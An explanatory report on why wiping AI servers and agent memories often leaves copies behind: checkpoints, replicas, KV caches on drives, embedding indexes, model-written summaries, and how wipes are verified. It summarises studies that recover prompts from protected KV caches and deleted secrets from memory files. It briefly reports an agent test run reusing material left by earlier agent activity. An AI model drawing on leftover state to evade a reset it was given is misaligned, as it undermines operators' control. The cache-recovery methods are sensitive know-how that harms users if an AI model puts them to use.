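| Checkpoint in object storage | to resume training | older versions of the file, if the storage keeps them |
| Replica | to survive the loss of a disk or site | the replica, if the system copies new files but not deletions |
| Backup or snapshot | to undo mistakes | the whole file, until the backup expires |
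| Model registry | to list the versions approved for use | the weights, if the registry holds only a link to them |
| Container image | to install a program with everything it needs | the file, in an earlier layer of the image |
| Cache on another server | to load the model faster | the copy on every other server that has run the model |

A container image is a stack of layers, each of which records the changes since the layer below. If one build step adds 140 GB of weights and a later step deletes them, the running program can't access them, but everyone who downloads the image still receives them.

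Larger services have cached copies on more servers. Tumkur and colleagues mention ServerlessLLM, which loads checkpoints quickly from several tiers of storage, and FlexGen, which can move both weights and KV caches onto solid-state drives. If ten servers run the same model and the operator wipes one, the other nine may still have it on their drives.

A reimaged server can also run the old model again even if nothing on it survived the wipe. When the server rejoins its cluster, the management software may download the model from the registry and start it, because the server is still assigned to run it. An operator who wants the model gone has to remove the assignment as well as the files.

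### How KV caches moved onto drives

Serving software originally kept KV caches in accelerator memory and discarded them when it ran out of room. Recomputing them took more work as conversations grew longer, because a chatbot or coding agent needs the same opening text on every turn. In *Building py-kvcache*, Kanichai, De Matteis and Trivedi (2026) found that a small model given a prompt of about 80,000 tokens produced the first word of its answer up to 32.8 times sooner when the server loaded the cache from main memory instead of recomputing it.

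Drives offered far more room than main memory at a lower price. In August 2024, DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese AI company, wrote that it appeared to be the first large provider to use disk caching extensively, which its model's unusually compact cache had made affordable. Mooncake combines the memory and drives of a cluster into one pool for caches, according to Tumkur and colleagues. LMCache can also send caches to remote stores, such as Amazon's S3 object storage or the database Redis. By 2026, the widely used serving program vLLM had a built-in option for moving caches from the GPU to main memory and then to a file system, Kanichai and colleagues report.

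Wiping one server doesn't erase caches kept on shared storage. llm-d is an open-source project for running language models across a cluster, and its *Tiered Prefix Cache* lists "persistence across restarts and failures" among the advantages of keeping caches there. A new server can use the existing caches immediately. The software that writes the caches doesn't delete any, so the operator has to provide a separate cleanup program. Google Cloud warns in its setup instructions that old cache files will otherwise fill the shared file system.

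The cleanup program that llm-d and Google Cloud describe removes the least recently used files when storage gets too full, not when files reach a certain age. On a large file system with little traffic, a user's conversation could therefore remain for months after the server that processed it is gone. The risk extends to small local machines. *Agent Memory Below the Prompt* (2026) describes a cache for agents on such machines that stays on disk through a full restart.

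Deleting one user's cache can be harder than deleting every user's cache. *A Flat KV Cache Storage Architecture for LLM Serving* (2026) explains that systems that move caches from memory to drives often pack pieces from different sessions into the same fixed-size containers. As a result, a single conversation is scattered across the drive.

Some operators may not need these copies. Kanichai and colleagues replayed recorded traffic from Alibaba's cloud on an NVIDIA H100. They found that the average request was too short to benefit from caching outside the GPU, and that GPU memory alone held enough reusable text. An operator with similar traffic could turn off the storage tier with little or no loss of speed, and would then have fewer copies to delete.

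### 81 to 240 terabytes a day

Irawan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gandalf*, estimated how much cache a busy service creates. They used two traces, each recording one day of requests to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and calculated how much cache two other models would have produced from the same requests:

| Trace | Qwen3.5-27B | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| June 8, 2026 | 81 TB | 199 TB |
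| June 21, 2026 | 98 TB | 240 TB |

The estimates varied more between models than between days. They apply to particular traffic and models, and they don't measure what Anthropic stores.

They also describe the amount generated, much of which would soon be out of use. Caches in active use peaked at 8.6 TB. If the eight cache drives of one DGX B300 had to take the full daily volume, they would fill in three to nine hours, and new caches would then have to replace old ones. Heavy traffic therefore removes old conversations from the cache fairly quickly, although the drives' flash may hold outdated pages for longer.

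So much writing also wears out the drives. Irawan and colleagues estimate that drives under this load would reach their rated limit after 0.2 to 0.4 years, compared with a five-year warranty. An operator who replaced them that often would have many more drives to sanitize.

Irawan and colleagues' system, Gandalf, makes drives last 7.3 times longer on average by writing less to them. It favors main memory for data that the model will use only once, and the drives for entries needed in every later turn. Operators therefore discard fewer drives, but the data left on each one can cover whole conversations.

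Providers also have reasons to keep caches longer. Irawan and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4.1 keeps most of its cache in persistent storage for at least 72 hours. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes storing the main part of the cache at about four bits per number, which nearly halves its size on the drives compared with the previous version. Smaller caches cost less to store for days.

### Can someone read a stored cache?

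A KV cache stores numbers instead of text, which protects the text only weakly. In the first layer of many models, some of these numbers depend only on the token and the model's weights, so anyone with a copy of the same model can match them back to words. Reading a cache this way is easier than reusing it, because reuse requires the same settings and an exact copy of the cache.

Some researchers have tried to hide the contents by scrambling the numbers with secret transformations and random reordering, which is faster than encrypting them. In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, KV-Cloak, on 3,000 real user prompts and eleven models, and recovered every token in the protected blocks they examined.

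The recovery didn't include the order of the words within each block of 16 tokens. A language model that guessed the order put 29% of tokens in the right place and reconstructed one of 602 prompts perfectly. The reconstructed prompts were still close in meaning to the originals, with a similarity score of 0.947 out of 1, though the same words in random order already scored 0.817. In another test, the researchers knew the text around a password, card number or other private value, and they picked the right value from a list of 100 candidates 97.5% of the time.

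The attacker must be able to read the stored cache and also send requests that the system protects with the same secrets. An employee with access to a live cache pool could do both, but the buyer of a used drive usually couldn't. When Yi and colleagues changed the secrets but reused their old calculations, recovery fell to 0.4%. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability.

Yi and colleagues propose encrypting the cache instead. Their prototype, VeilKV, ties each private part of a cache to its owner, the request and a key version, and rejected all 493,640 altered or mismatched caches in their tests. It can store a shared opening text once and protect each user's continuation separately. It was also slower than scrambling on an 8-billion-parameter model:

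| Median time per operation | KV-Cloak | VeilKV |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the cache | 32–33 ms | 103–555 ms |
| Restoring it | 50–52 ms | 37–494 ms |

The longer times are for longer prompts. Most of the delay comes from moving data to the main processor and encrypting it there. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) also found that encrypting large caches adds significant overhead, and avoids this by moving the caches to a protected area of main memory. That works for overflow from the GPU but doesn't protect a cache on a drive.

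Encrypting stored caches would also let the operator erase them by destroying a key. VeilKV isn't ready to do this in production. Yi and colleagues note that it would still need hardware to isolate the keys and a safeguard against someone restoring an old record of key versions.

### What providers promise to delete

Customers of AI services can't inspect the provider's drives, so they depend on its published terms. The terms for cached prompts differ considerably:

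| Service | Where the cache may be | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | GPU-local storage, encrypted | at least 30 minutes or 12 hours, as the customer chooses |
| OpenAI, older models | GPU-local storage, encrypted | up to one hour or up to 24 hours, depending on the setting |
| Microsoft Azure, in-memory caching | memory | at most one hour after the last use |
| Microsoft Azure, extended caching | GPU-local storage when memory is full | up to 24 hours |
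| DeepSeek | disk | usually a few hours to a few days after it falls out of use |
| Kimi | not specified here | until it has been inactive for the period the customer chose |

The figures for newer OpenAI models are minimums. OpenAI says that it may keep entries longer and that the 12-hour option "does not set a deletion deadline", so a customer who needs data gone by a certain time has to look at the general data-retention policy. Microsoft gives an upper limit for both of its options.

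Defaults matter too, because many customers never change them. According to DeepSeek's *Context Caching*, every request creates a disk cache by default unless an existing one covers it. On older OpenAI models that offer both settings, the 24-hour setting is the default for organizations without Zero Data Retention, an arrangement that limits what OpenAI stores. Customers of Kimi, the service of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can't clear a cache manually and have to wait for it to expire.

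A drive may still hold a cache's old pages after the cache expires. OpenAI's encryption should make those pages unreadable once no copy of the key exists.

AWS's quick erase of local drives doesn't erase copies in object storage or snapshots. When a customer deletes a file from cloud storage, the provider may make it inaccessible within seconds, remove the replicas later and let the backups expire after weeks or months. The contract should give a deadline for each step.

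The customer's position also depends on who holds the encryption keys. If the provider manages them, the customer has to trust the provider to destroy them. A customer who controls the keys can cut off access to the backups without waiting for them to expire, but this doesn't affect data the provider has already decrypted for use, such as weights in accelerator memory.

### Why the inventory comes before the wipe

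The machine that an operator is about to wipe may hold the best record of where its data went. Its settings show which storage it was connected to, its scheduled jobs show what it backed up, and its logs may list uploads to other systems. Wiping first destroys this evidence but leaves the copies. A safer order is:

1. Save the machine's storage settings, job schedules and transfer logs somewhere secure.
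2. Use them to list every copy, including those in backups, registries and container images.
3. For each copy, record the owner, the expiry date and the key that protects it.
4. Decide which copies to keep, and stop the jobs that would make new ones.
5. Delete the rest or destroy their keys, then wipe the machine.

An operator can search for copies of a file by its hash, since identical files have the same hash even if their names differ. But this finds only exact copies. A version that is fine-tuned, quantized or saved in another format has a different hash, and so does each shard of a checkpoint. To find these, the operator also needs records of which files were made from which.

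Separate keys make deletion much easier. In a common arrangement, every file has its own data key, and a single master key for the model encrypts all the data keys. Destroying the master key makes all 76,800 files in the earlier example unreadable, including those in backups that won't expire for months. Each data key encrypts only one file instead of all 147 TB, which also avoids the limits on how much data one key should protect.

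Each master key has to cover only data that the operator would want to delete together. If one key covers the whole company, destroying it to remove one model would make everything else unreadable too. A separate key for each model lets the operator retire one model alone, just as a separate key for each customer lets a cloud provider remove one customer's data. A customer's private fine-tuned version of a model needs its own key or the customer's key.

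Destroying an encryption key doesn't remove the need for an inventory of copies. Someone may have exported an unencrypted copy to another company or left one in a server's cache, and destroying the key doesn't affect either copy. Key-management services also often wait days or weeks before destroying a key, in case the request was a mistake. During that time, an administrator can cancel the deletion and the data is still recoverable.

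### Copies that companies keep on purpose

Some copies should survive because a company may need old weights to investigate a failure, reproduce a result or obey a court order to preserve evidence. After its July 2026 security incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated the prototype involved, encrypted it and restricted it from research access.

Cryptographic erase destroys the encryption key, but a company that retains an encrypted model keeps the key, so someone with access can decrypt the model and run it again on suitable hardware. The inventory should name who can use the key, why the copy exists and when someone will review the decision to keep it. If the reason no longer applies, the company can erase the copy by destroying the key, provided that no unencrypted copy remains.

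Future systems may also keep caches after a session ends. Kfir and Kfir propose saving the KV cache of every session with a personal assistant as long-term memory, within a storage budget. Their design always keeps the original text too, so deleting a user's caches would free terabytes of storage but leave the full text of the conversations.

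## Does deleting an agent's memory remove what it held?

Deleting one entry from an agent's memory often leaves the information behind, because the agent has usually copied it into other entries. In experiments published in 2026, researchers recovered deleted facts from summaries, database files and ordinary messages that implied the facts when read together. Deleting an encryption key that also covers the copies can make them unreadable, but it also erases a lot that the user wanted to keep, unless the agent writes its memories from short pieces of conversation.

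### How one message becomes many entries

An agent's long-term memory grows in a loop. When new messages arrive, the memory software searches for related older entries and puts both in the model's prompt. The model uses them to write new entries, such as a fact about the user or a summary of the session. Later searches retrieve those entries too, so the model writes new memories partly from older ones. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane ran ten long conversations, totaling 5,953 messages, through such a loop. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 2,229 summaries and facts from them.

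The software also turns each entry into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the entry's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can find a relevant entry even if it shares no words with the question.

Ameur and colleagues use a door code to show what this means for deletion. Alice tells her assistant that her new code is 74200. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate fact, both containing the code. A week later it writes a profile of Alice from the summary. If Alice then asks it to forget her message and the software deletes only that message, the code remains in the fact, the summary and the profile. It may also be in unused parts of the database file, in the search index and in last night's backup.

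Software can delete copies of a memory only if it can locate them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes deletion as a cascade through logs, summaries, embeddings and cached prompts. Many systems condense messages into a summary without recording which messages went into it, so nobody can reliably trace the cascade afterwards.

"Forgetting" may also mean something weaker than deletion. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) uses the word for making an entry less likely to be retrieved while some version of it stays in storage. Kumiho, one system in that survey, keeps every outdated version so that people can audit the history, but leaves these versions out of normal searches. The operator therefore still has the old entry in storage, even though the user may never see it again.

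### When the request changes nothing

Users usually ask an agent to forget something in ordinary conversation, but nothing is deleted unless the request reaches the memory store. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it often doesn't. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, they tested six memory systems with up to three language models each, using 50 long generated conversations containing 135 requests to forget. To pass, a system had to stop revealing the information, even under five kinds of indirect or manipulative questioning, while still answering questions about unrelated facts and remaining able to learn a similar fact later.

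No combination of system and model passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. The standard is strict, since one wrong answer fails the whole request. But the memory systems did badly even on direct questions about the forgotten facts, earning credit for only 7% to 41%.

The simplest system stored the request to forget as just another message. A second system compressed each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edited the notes. LangMem did delete entries, but with one of the models it also removed facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address.

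Commercial assistants have similar problems. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows examples from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. In Copilot, a user removed a fact from the saved memories and asked the assistant to forget it, but the assistant mentioned it again because it was still in the chat history. In Gemini, the user could delete individual prompts, but the assistant's earlier replies still indirectly revealed the information. These are single demonstrations and don't show how often this happens.

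According to OpenAI's help page on memory, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. To remove a remembered fact, the user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where the fact first came up, and also check the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), stored files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

### What stays in the files

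Someone with access to the storage may be able to find an entry that the agent no longer can. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) identifies the search index as one place to look. Many embedding databases link each embedding to its nearest neighbors and search by following these links. Removing an embedding would break the links, so the software usually leaves it in place, marks it as deleted and skips it in the results.

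Chakraborttii and colleagues stored embeddings of 5,000 Wikipedia articles in three such products and deleted 500:

- ChromaDB returned nothing for the deleted records through its normal interface, but all 500 embeddings were intact in its index file.
- FAISS has no delete function for the type of index they tested, so every embedding stays.
- Weaviate uses a file format that they couldn't read. Its disk use grew from 52.5 MB to 55.4 MB after the deletion, which suggests that the embeddings remained but doesn't prove it.

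An embedding isn't text, but other researchers had already trained software to guess the text behind one. How well it worked on the deleted embeddings depended heavily on the data:

| Deleted data | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|
| 98 biographies of living people | 25.5% of personal names, 46.4% of places |
| 1,000 synthetic clinical records | 49.9% of patients' surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no birth dates |
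| 100 real intensive-care records | almost nothing |
| 158 photographs of faces | the right person in 99% of cases |

The face result is less alarming than it looks, because the researchers matched each deleted photograph to other pictures of the same people that were still in the database. The intensive-care result may be too reassuring, because after the researchers trained the software further on medical text, its reconstructions of the records set aside for that test overlapped with the originals about as much as its reconstructions of the Wikipedia articles had. An old index file can therefore reveal more as the software improves.

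The text itself may also survive. Ameur and colleagues gave mem0, an open-source memory program, six messages containing three secrets, and it wrote 11 memories. They searched for memories about the topics of the secrets and deleted the three matches. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in mem0's files. One of those files was a history database that keeps the text of deleted memories by design.

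The agent itself would not retrieve any of this leftover data, so the data counts as recoverable traces. But reading it takes much less effort than reading the chips of a dismantled drive, because a copy of the files is enough.

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a cryptographic erase, which encrypts each user's embeddings with a separate key and deletes the key when the embeddings must be removed. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings and reduced recovery to zero. But if the operator keeps the key in an ordinary SQLite database, the deleted key can remain readable in unused parts of the file, so they recommend storing keys in protected hardware.

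### Copies that the model wrote

Summaries are a more serious problem than leftover index files, because the agent still reads them. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much summaries reveal by comparing pairs of agents. One agent received an invented secret and built up its memory, and then the researchers deleted the original record. The other went through the same steps without seeing the secret. The researchers then asked each agent for the secret once, so any difference between their answers had to come from the deleted record.

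The researchers tested two sets of 200 fictional users, the second with names and wording that they had held back. With hierarchical memory, which adds a summary to the raw records, the agent revealed 68% of the deleted secrets in the first set and 64% in the second. The agent that had never seen the secrets revealed none. Flat memory contains only the raw records, so no summary kept a copy, and the agent revealed none of the deleted secrets in the cases they tested.

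The "summary" in this experiment was the old records joined word for word, so deleting the originals always left a copy. The experiment measured whether the model would reveal that copy. A quarter of the fictional users had a secret whose parts were in separate records, and the agent never combined them. It revealed 91% and 85% of the other users' secrets.

In a follow-up, memory contained the parts of the secret but not the complete secret, and the model had the rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the secret in 62% to 99% of cases. When Saleh and colleagues left out one part, no model produced the whole secret, though all three usually still revealed the other parts.

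The agent can also restore what the user deleted by writing a recovered secret back into memory, which may make the secret easier to find next time. In one test, the main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recovered 76 secrets and repeated 64 of them in a new session. When the researchers let it write them back first, it repeated all 76. Two other models showed no consistent effect.

Ameur and colleagues used summaries and facts that a model had actually written. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in the ten conversations and then asked the system to forget the messages containing them. They assumed that an attacker later obtains every file, including the old ones, and the system's current keys.

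| Method of deletion | Secrets the attacker recovers, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Deleting the message in the usual way | 70 |
| Destroying a key that belongs to that message alone | 67 |
| Destroying a key for a period of five sessions and re-encrypting the rest | 67 |
| Destroying a key on which all derived entries depend | 0 |

These counts include a few cases where a surviving entry mentioned only the topic, for example that Alice has a new door code. The model had copied the exact secret into a summary or fact for 60 of the 71.

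Using separate keys did not help remove the model's own copies, which had other keys. The five-session key is a version of the fix from *Ghost Vectors*. It works for embeddings of the deleted message but leaves everything the model wrote based on that message.

### Recording where each entry came from

Software can find the derived entries if it records the sources of each one when the model writes it. Saleh and colleagues kept such a record, and when they deleted every summary that drew on a secret and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining messages, recovery of the secret fell to zero. Their record was complete because they had designed the whole memory system themselves, which is rarely true of a commercial product.

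Ohrimenko built DeLLM, a system that keeps this record for conversations. It treats every message in the model's prompt as a possible source of the reply. If the user deletes a message, DeLLM also deletes every reply that had the message in its prompt, every later reply that used one of those, and so on. To keep this chain of deletions short, it includes at most five relevant earlier messages in each prompt instead of the whole conversation.

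She tested it on 100 fictional people, each of whom shared ten facts and then asked the system to remove one. An ordinary model with memory still answered 96% or more of the questions about removed facts, while DeLLM answered 2.5%, close to the 1% to 2% that a model with no memory got right by guessing. DeLLM still answered every question about the facts that people had kept. In a smaller test, deleting all messages similar to the request matched DeLLM's deletion rate only by removing so much that the system could answer just 26% of the questions about facts it should have kept.

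DeLLM controls what the model can see. It can carry out a deletion by marking messages as unavailable, so it doesn't guarantee that a stolen copy of the storage is unreadable. Making a stolen copy unreadable requires building the record of sources into the encryption.

### Keys that follow the copies

Ameur and colleagues designed a scheme, Linera, in which the key for each entry depends on the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote that entry. In ordinary cryptographic erase, the operator has to know which key protects which data. In Linera, destroying the key of the original message also makes the keys of its descendants impossible to compute. It works like this:

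1. The system holds one master secret, S, and gives every entry a random label, t.
2. For an original message, it calculates a key from the master secret and the label.
3. When the model writes a summary or fact, the system records everything in the prompt as the new entry's parents.
4. It calculates the new entry's key from all the parents' keys together with a value for the entry's own label.
5. When the user asks it to forget a message, it replaces S with a version that can produce the value for every label except that one.

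Written as formulas, where F calculates a value from the master secret and H mixes its inputs into a new key:

Key of a message = F(S, t)

Key of a derived entry = H(keys of all parents, F(S, t))

In Alice's case, forgetting her message makes its key impossible to calculate. The summary and the fact each need that key, so the system can't decrypt them either. The profile needs the summary's key, so it becomes unreadable too. The system doesn't have to locate any of these entries or their encrypted copies in old backups. Other messages from that day have their own keys and stay readable.

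Cryptographers have known how to do the last step for years. The master secret is the top of a tree in which each value produces two values below it, and nobody can calculate a value from the ones below it. Each value at the bottom belongs to one label. To forget a label, the system deletes every value on the path from the top down to it and keeps the neighbor that branches off at each level. The system can still calculate every other label's value from those neighbors. The labels have 32 bits, so one deletion adds at most 32 stored values of 40 bytes each, or 1,280 bytes.

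Linera protects embeddings in a similar way. It stores them in small groups, and each group's key depends on the keys of all its entries. If the user deletes an entry, the system rebuilds the group without it, and old copies of the group become unreadable.

The guarantee depends on counting everything in the prompt as a parent of the new entry. A narrower rule, which counted only the three items most similar to the new entry, erased much less, but surviving entries still mentioned the topic of 13 of the 71 secrets. The narrower rule fails when the model picks up a detail from an item that looked irrelevant.

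### The price in lost memories

Counting everything in the prompt also erases entries that have nothing to do with the deleted message. A summary of a long session loses its key if the user deletes any one of the messages behind it. If a memory draws on f messages and the user deletes a random share p of all messages, the chance of losing that memory is about:

1 − (1 − p)^f

For a memory based on four messages, deleting 1% of all messages gives a 3.9% chance of losing it. For one based on 100 messages, the chance is 63%. Summaries of whole sessions in the experiment drew on 182 messages on average, because the model also read earlier summaries, which had sources of their own. Ameur and colleagues compared these with facts that the model wrote from windows of four turns:

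| | Whole sessions | Four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of messages behind each memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories lost after deleting 1% of messages | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Memories lost after deleting 10% of messages | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score before any deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after deleting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| The same, after rewriting lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |

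The answer score measures how closely the agent's answers match the correct ones, out of 100, and covers only questions whose source messages survived. Shorter windows were better on every measure in this test, even before any deletion. The model can also rewrite the lost summaries from the messages that remain. After a 1% deletion, rewriting the session summaries for 169 sessions took 19 minutes on one GPU.

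Existing memory programs may need changes to use the scheme without losing many memories. mem0 shows the model the last ten messages whenever it writes a memory, so each memory has many parents. In the six-message test, Linera left none of the secrets in mem0's files, but only one of the 11 memories survived. In a 60-message run, three of 130 survived.

The researchers used open models with at most 7 billion parameters. A larger model might copy secrets more or less often, which would change how much the other methods leak but not the mathematics of the keys. Linera also needs access to the whole prompt. If a tool gives the model information by another route, Linera doesn't record that information as a parent, and anything the model writes from it can survive deletion.

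### Facts that the remaining messages imply

Keys that follow derivation can't help if another message independently contains the same information. If Alice mentions her door code again the next day, forgetting the first message leaves the second untouched. It is harder to remove a fact that no surviving message states but several together imply.

*MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 456 such facts in 15 fictional stories, which each covered one to three months and averaged almost 2,900 turns. In one story, a user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the wife of its chief financial officer. A reader can still work this out from ordinary messages about the firm, its owner, her husband and his job. On average, eight such messages supported each fact, in about 16 different combinations, and no single message was enough to reveal it.

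The researchers compared three kinds of deletion across five memory designs and four language models. After each deletion, they asked about the fact in two ways. In one test, the agent had to search for the evidence itself. In the other, they gave the same model all the surviving evidence directly.

| What they deleted | Facts recovered through the agent's own search | Facts recovered from all surviving evidence |
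|---|---|---|
| The message that stated the fact, and everything derived from it | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| The same, plus the ten turns that ranked highest in a search for the request | 10–44% | 48–86% |
| The same, plus ten turns that a language model chose from the top 20 | 4–33% | 39–76% |

The deletion in the first row is close to what a complete record of sources would achieve, yet it left nearly all the facts recoverable. The middle column shows why a user might believe the deletion had worked. An agent that can't answer may have failed to find evidence that a differently worded question could still bring up.

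Five well-chosen extra deletions were enough to protect any of the facts, so ten should have been plenty. The search was the main obstacle, because the 20 candidates contained only about half of the evidence. In a test on 144 of the facts, Zhang and colleagues let the language model choose from 60 candidates instead, still deleting only ten, and recovery from the surviving evidence fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. Deleting all 20 of the original candidates reduced it by at most 6.5 points.

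The right-hand column describes an unusually well-informed reader, who already has the relevant messages out of thousands. The researchers also wrote the stories so that every fact could be inferred from other messages. Nobody has measured how often this is possible in real conversations, where many secrets, such as a random door code, can't be inferred from anything else.

### Editing a memory and wiping it

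All of these experiments deleted part of a memory and left the rest in use. They tested confidentiality by measuring whether someone could recover a user's information from what remained. None of them erased an agent's whole store, restarted the agent and checked whether it continued from where it had stopped, so high recovery rates after selective deletion are not evidence that an agent can survive a wipe.

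Erasing everything is in some ways easier, because the operator deletes the summaries, facts and embeddings together and doesn't need to know which summary came from which message. The agents in these studies stored what they learned outside the model, so its weights don't contain the erased memories either. If the operator encrypted the whole store from the start, a cryptographic erase also covers the old pages and index files.

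An agent whose memory store has been emptied could still get the old information back from other places, such as a backup or a connected app. Xie and colleagues note that tool-using agents can leave values in caches, logs and outside services, which their tests didn't cover. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that a later test run had used material left behind by earlier agent activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. An operator who wants an agent to start fresh should therefore clear the memory store and every other place where earlier agents could write.

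## How can anyone check that a wipe worked?

An operator can easily check that an erase command finished, but it is much harder to check that the data is gone. An operator can read only part of a drive's storage, and testing a sample of drives can miss a fault in the others. Another approach is to fill a device's memory with random data and then test whether the device holds all of it. This works even if someone has tampered with the device's software, but engineers have only begun to try it on AI hardware.

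### Did the command finish, and did it work?

NIST distinguishes *verification*, which means inspecting the outcome of a wipe to see whether the operation completed successfully, from *validation*, which means deciding whether the wipe sanitized the data. NIST kept this distinction in the final version of SP 800-88 Revision 2, and according to Blancco, a compliant program should include both.

In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard say that verifying an overwrite or erase command mostly means reading the software's report. Staff check whether the tool finished, whether it logged any errors and whether the drive is in good health. If the drive was destroyed, they inspect the remains.

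Validation ends in a decision to accept or reject the wipe. If the operator rejects it, staff have to repeat it with another technique or move to a stronger method. The draft gives several reasons for doubt that a success message wouldn't reveal:

- Errors may have made part of the drive inaccessible, even though the rest works normally.
- The technique may not suit the medium, as when someone degausses a solid-state drive.
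- An overwrite may have missed the drive's spare capacity.
- The person who did the work may have been unqualified, or the equipment badly calibrated.

None of this requires anyone to look for leftover data. The draft drops almost all of the 2014 guide's language on verification, and Chandramouli and Hibbard consider reading back a wiped drive, even in part, unnecessary unless the organization requires it. Validation is therefore largely a judgment based on records, and the most important record is often the drive's own status report.

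### What a certificate can't prove

The draft recommends a certificate for each medium that staff have sanitized, though an organization may skip this for large numbers of drives with data of very low confidentiality. A full certificate includes:

| Subject | Details |
|---|---|
| The medium | manufacturer, model, serial number, type, source |
| The wipe | method, technique, tool and version |
| The check | how staff verified the result, such as in full or by quick sampling |
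| The people | name, position, contact details, date, place, signature |
| What happens next | destination, if known |

The organization can also record where it keeps backups of the data. This optional field may be the most useful one for an AI server, because copies on other machines are more likely to survive than data on the wiped drive.

A certificate shows who takes responsibility for wiping a particular drive and which tool they used. It doesn't show what is on the chips, since the person who signed it may have seen only a success message. Chandramouli and Hibbard include a sample statement in which an imaginary manufacturer describes how its drive handles a defect where an encryption key is stored. The drive tries to rewrite that location, continues with the cryptographic erase and reports success if everything else worked. A copy of the key might survive in the defective spot, and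 the certificate wouldn't show it.

The draft advises buyers to ask manufacturers which areas each erase command leaves out, how long it should take and what any validation tests found. Operators can use the expected time as a simple check, since something is wrong if a 3.84 TB drive reports a completed overwrite after two seconds.

To find drives that never arrived for wiping, the operator needs records made when each drive entered the organization, left its machine and arrived for wiping.

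### Why reading a drive back is hard

The obvious test is to read the drive and look for old data. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) calls reading every physical block the most reliable check, but impractical because of the enormous time and cost. Reading through the drive's normal interface is cheaper, and if the drive reads as fast as it writes, this takes no longer than overwriting it once.

But Geldman and Hatfield, of the drive manufacturers Kioxia and Seagate, point out that such an audit covers only the accessible storage, not the drive's spare capacity or retired blocks.

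Even the accessible part of a drive may be unreadable after an erase. A drive stores check bits with its data to detect errors. *Storage Sanitization* (Suhler, 2024) explains that a block erase or cryptographic erase can leave check bits that no longer match the contents. The drive then returns an error, and the auditor can't tell whether the old data is gone or the drive failed to read it.

An earlier feature of the NVMe standard, introduced in version 1.3, was meant to make audits possible. It let an operator keep a drive's addresses mapped to the flash after a Sanitize command, so that someone could inspect the result. But Geldman and Hatfield report that integrity checks in some products prevented this inspection.

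An addition to the standard called TP4152, which was new in 2024, deals with the read errors. It works as follows:

1. The operator runs the Sanitize command. The drive refuses ordinary reads and writes until it has finished, and resumes the erase if someone cuts the power.
2. After a successful erase, the drive enters a "media verification" state.
3. An auditor reads the drive, which can now return what it finds on the flash even if the check bits don't match.
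4. When the drive leaves this state, it disconnects all its addresses from the flash that the auditor has just read.

Two reads of the same location on a wiped drive may give different results. Suhler explains that this keeps anyone from using repeated raw reads to work out how reliable the manufacturer's flash is. An auditor therefore shouldn't expect a uniform pattern from a wiped drive, but readable text from an old conversation would show that the erase had failed.

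TP4152 doesn't let an auditor check hidden capacity, because the auditor still reads through ordinary addresses. The auditor also depends on the same firmware that carried out the erase. Reading the drive reveals even less after a cryptographic erase, because encrypted data looks random whether or not a copy of the key survives.

Suhler raises a similar question about Key Per I/O, a feature that lets a server encrypt each write with a different key. A separate management system stores the keys, and the drive holds them only while it has power. To erase one person's data, the operator deletes that person's key, but then has to prove that no other copy exists. In 2024, an IEEE working group was exploring a certification program for sanitization, which could give buyers better evidence than they can collect themselves.

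### How many drives should an operator check?

Suppose an operator has a test that reliably detects a failed wipe, perhaps because a laboratory dismantles the drives. Testing every drive would be too expensive, and dismantling a drive ruins it, so the operator tests a random sample. If 1% of wipes fail independently of each other, each tested drive has a 99% chance of being clean. The chance that 300 tests miss every failure is:

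0.99^300 ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

A clean result from 300 drives is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. Rarer failures need much larger samples:

| Share of wipes that fail | Chance that 300 tests find none | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 |

A thousand servers like the DGX B300 contain 10,000 drives. If the wipe failed on 0.5% of them, 50 would still hold data, and the operator would have more than a one-in-five chance of not noticing.

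A test that misses some failures has the same effect on the results as a lower failure rate. If 1% of wipes fail but the test detects only half of those failures, because the rest left data only in hidden capacity, 300 tests would again find nothing 22% of the time.

The calculation also treats wipe failures as independent. That is reasonable for accidents such as a technician skipping a drive, but not for a firmware bug, which every drive with that firmware shares. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 drives belong to a model whose erase command does nothing. A random sample of 300 would contain none of them 54% of the time, whereas testing one drive of each model would find the fault. Operators should therefore test drives from every combination of model and firmware version.

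Other bugs appear only under certain conditions. Two of the drives that researchers dismantled in 2011 erased their data only if the firmware had recently been reset. If an operator had tested 300 such drives just after a reset, all of them would have passed, and the 300 tests would have revealed no more than a single test.

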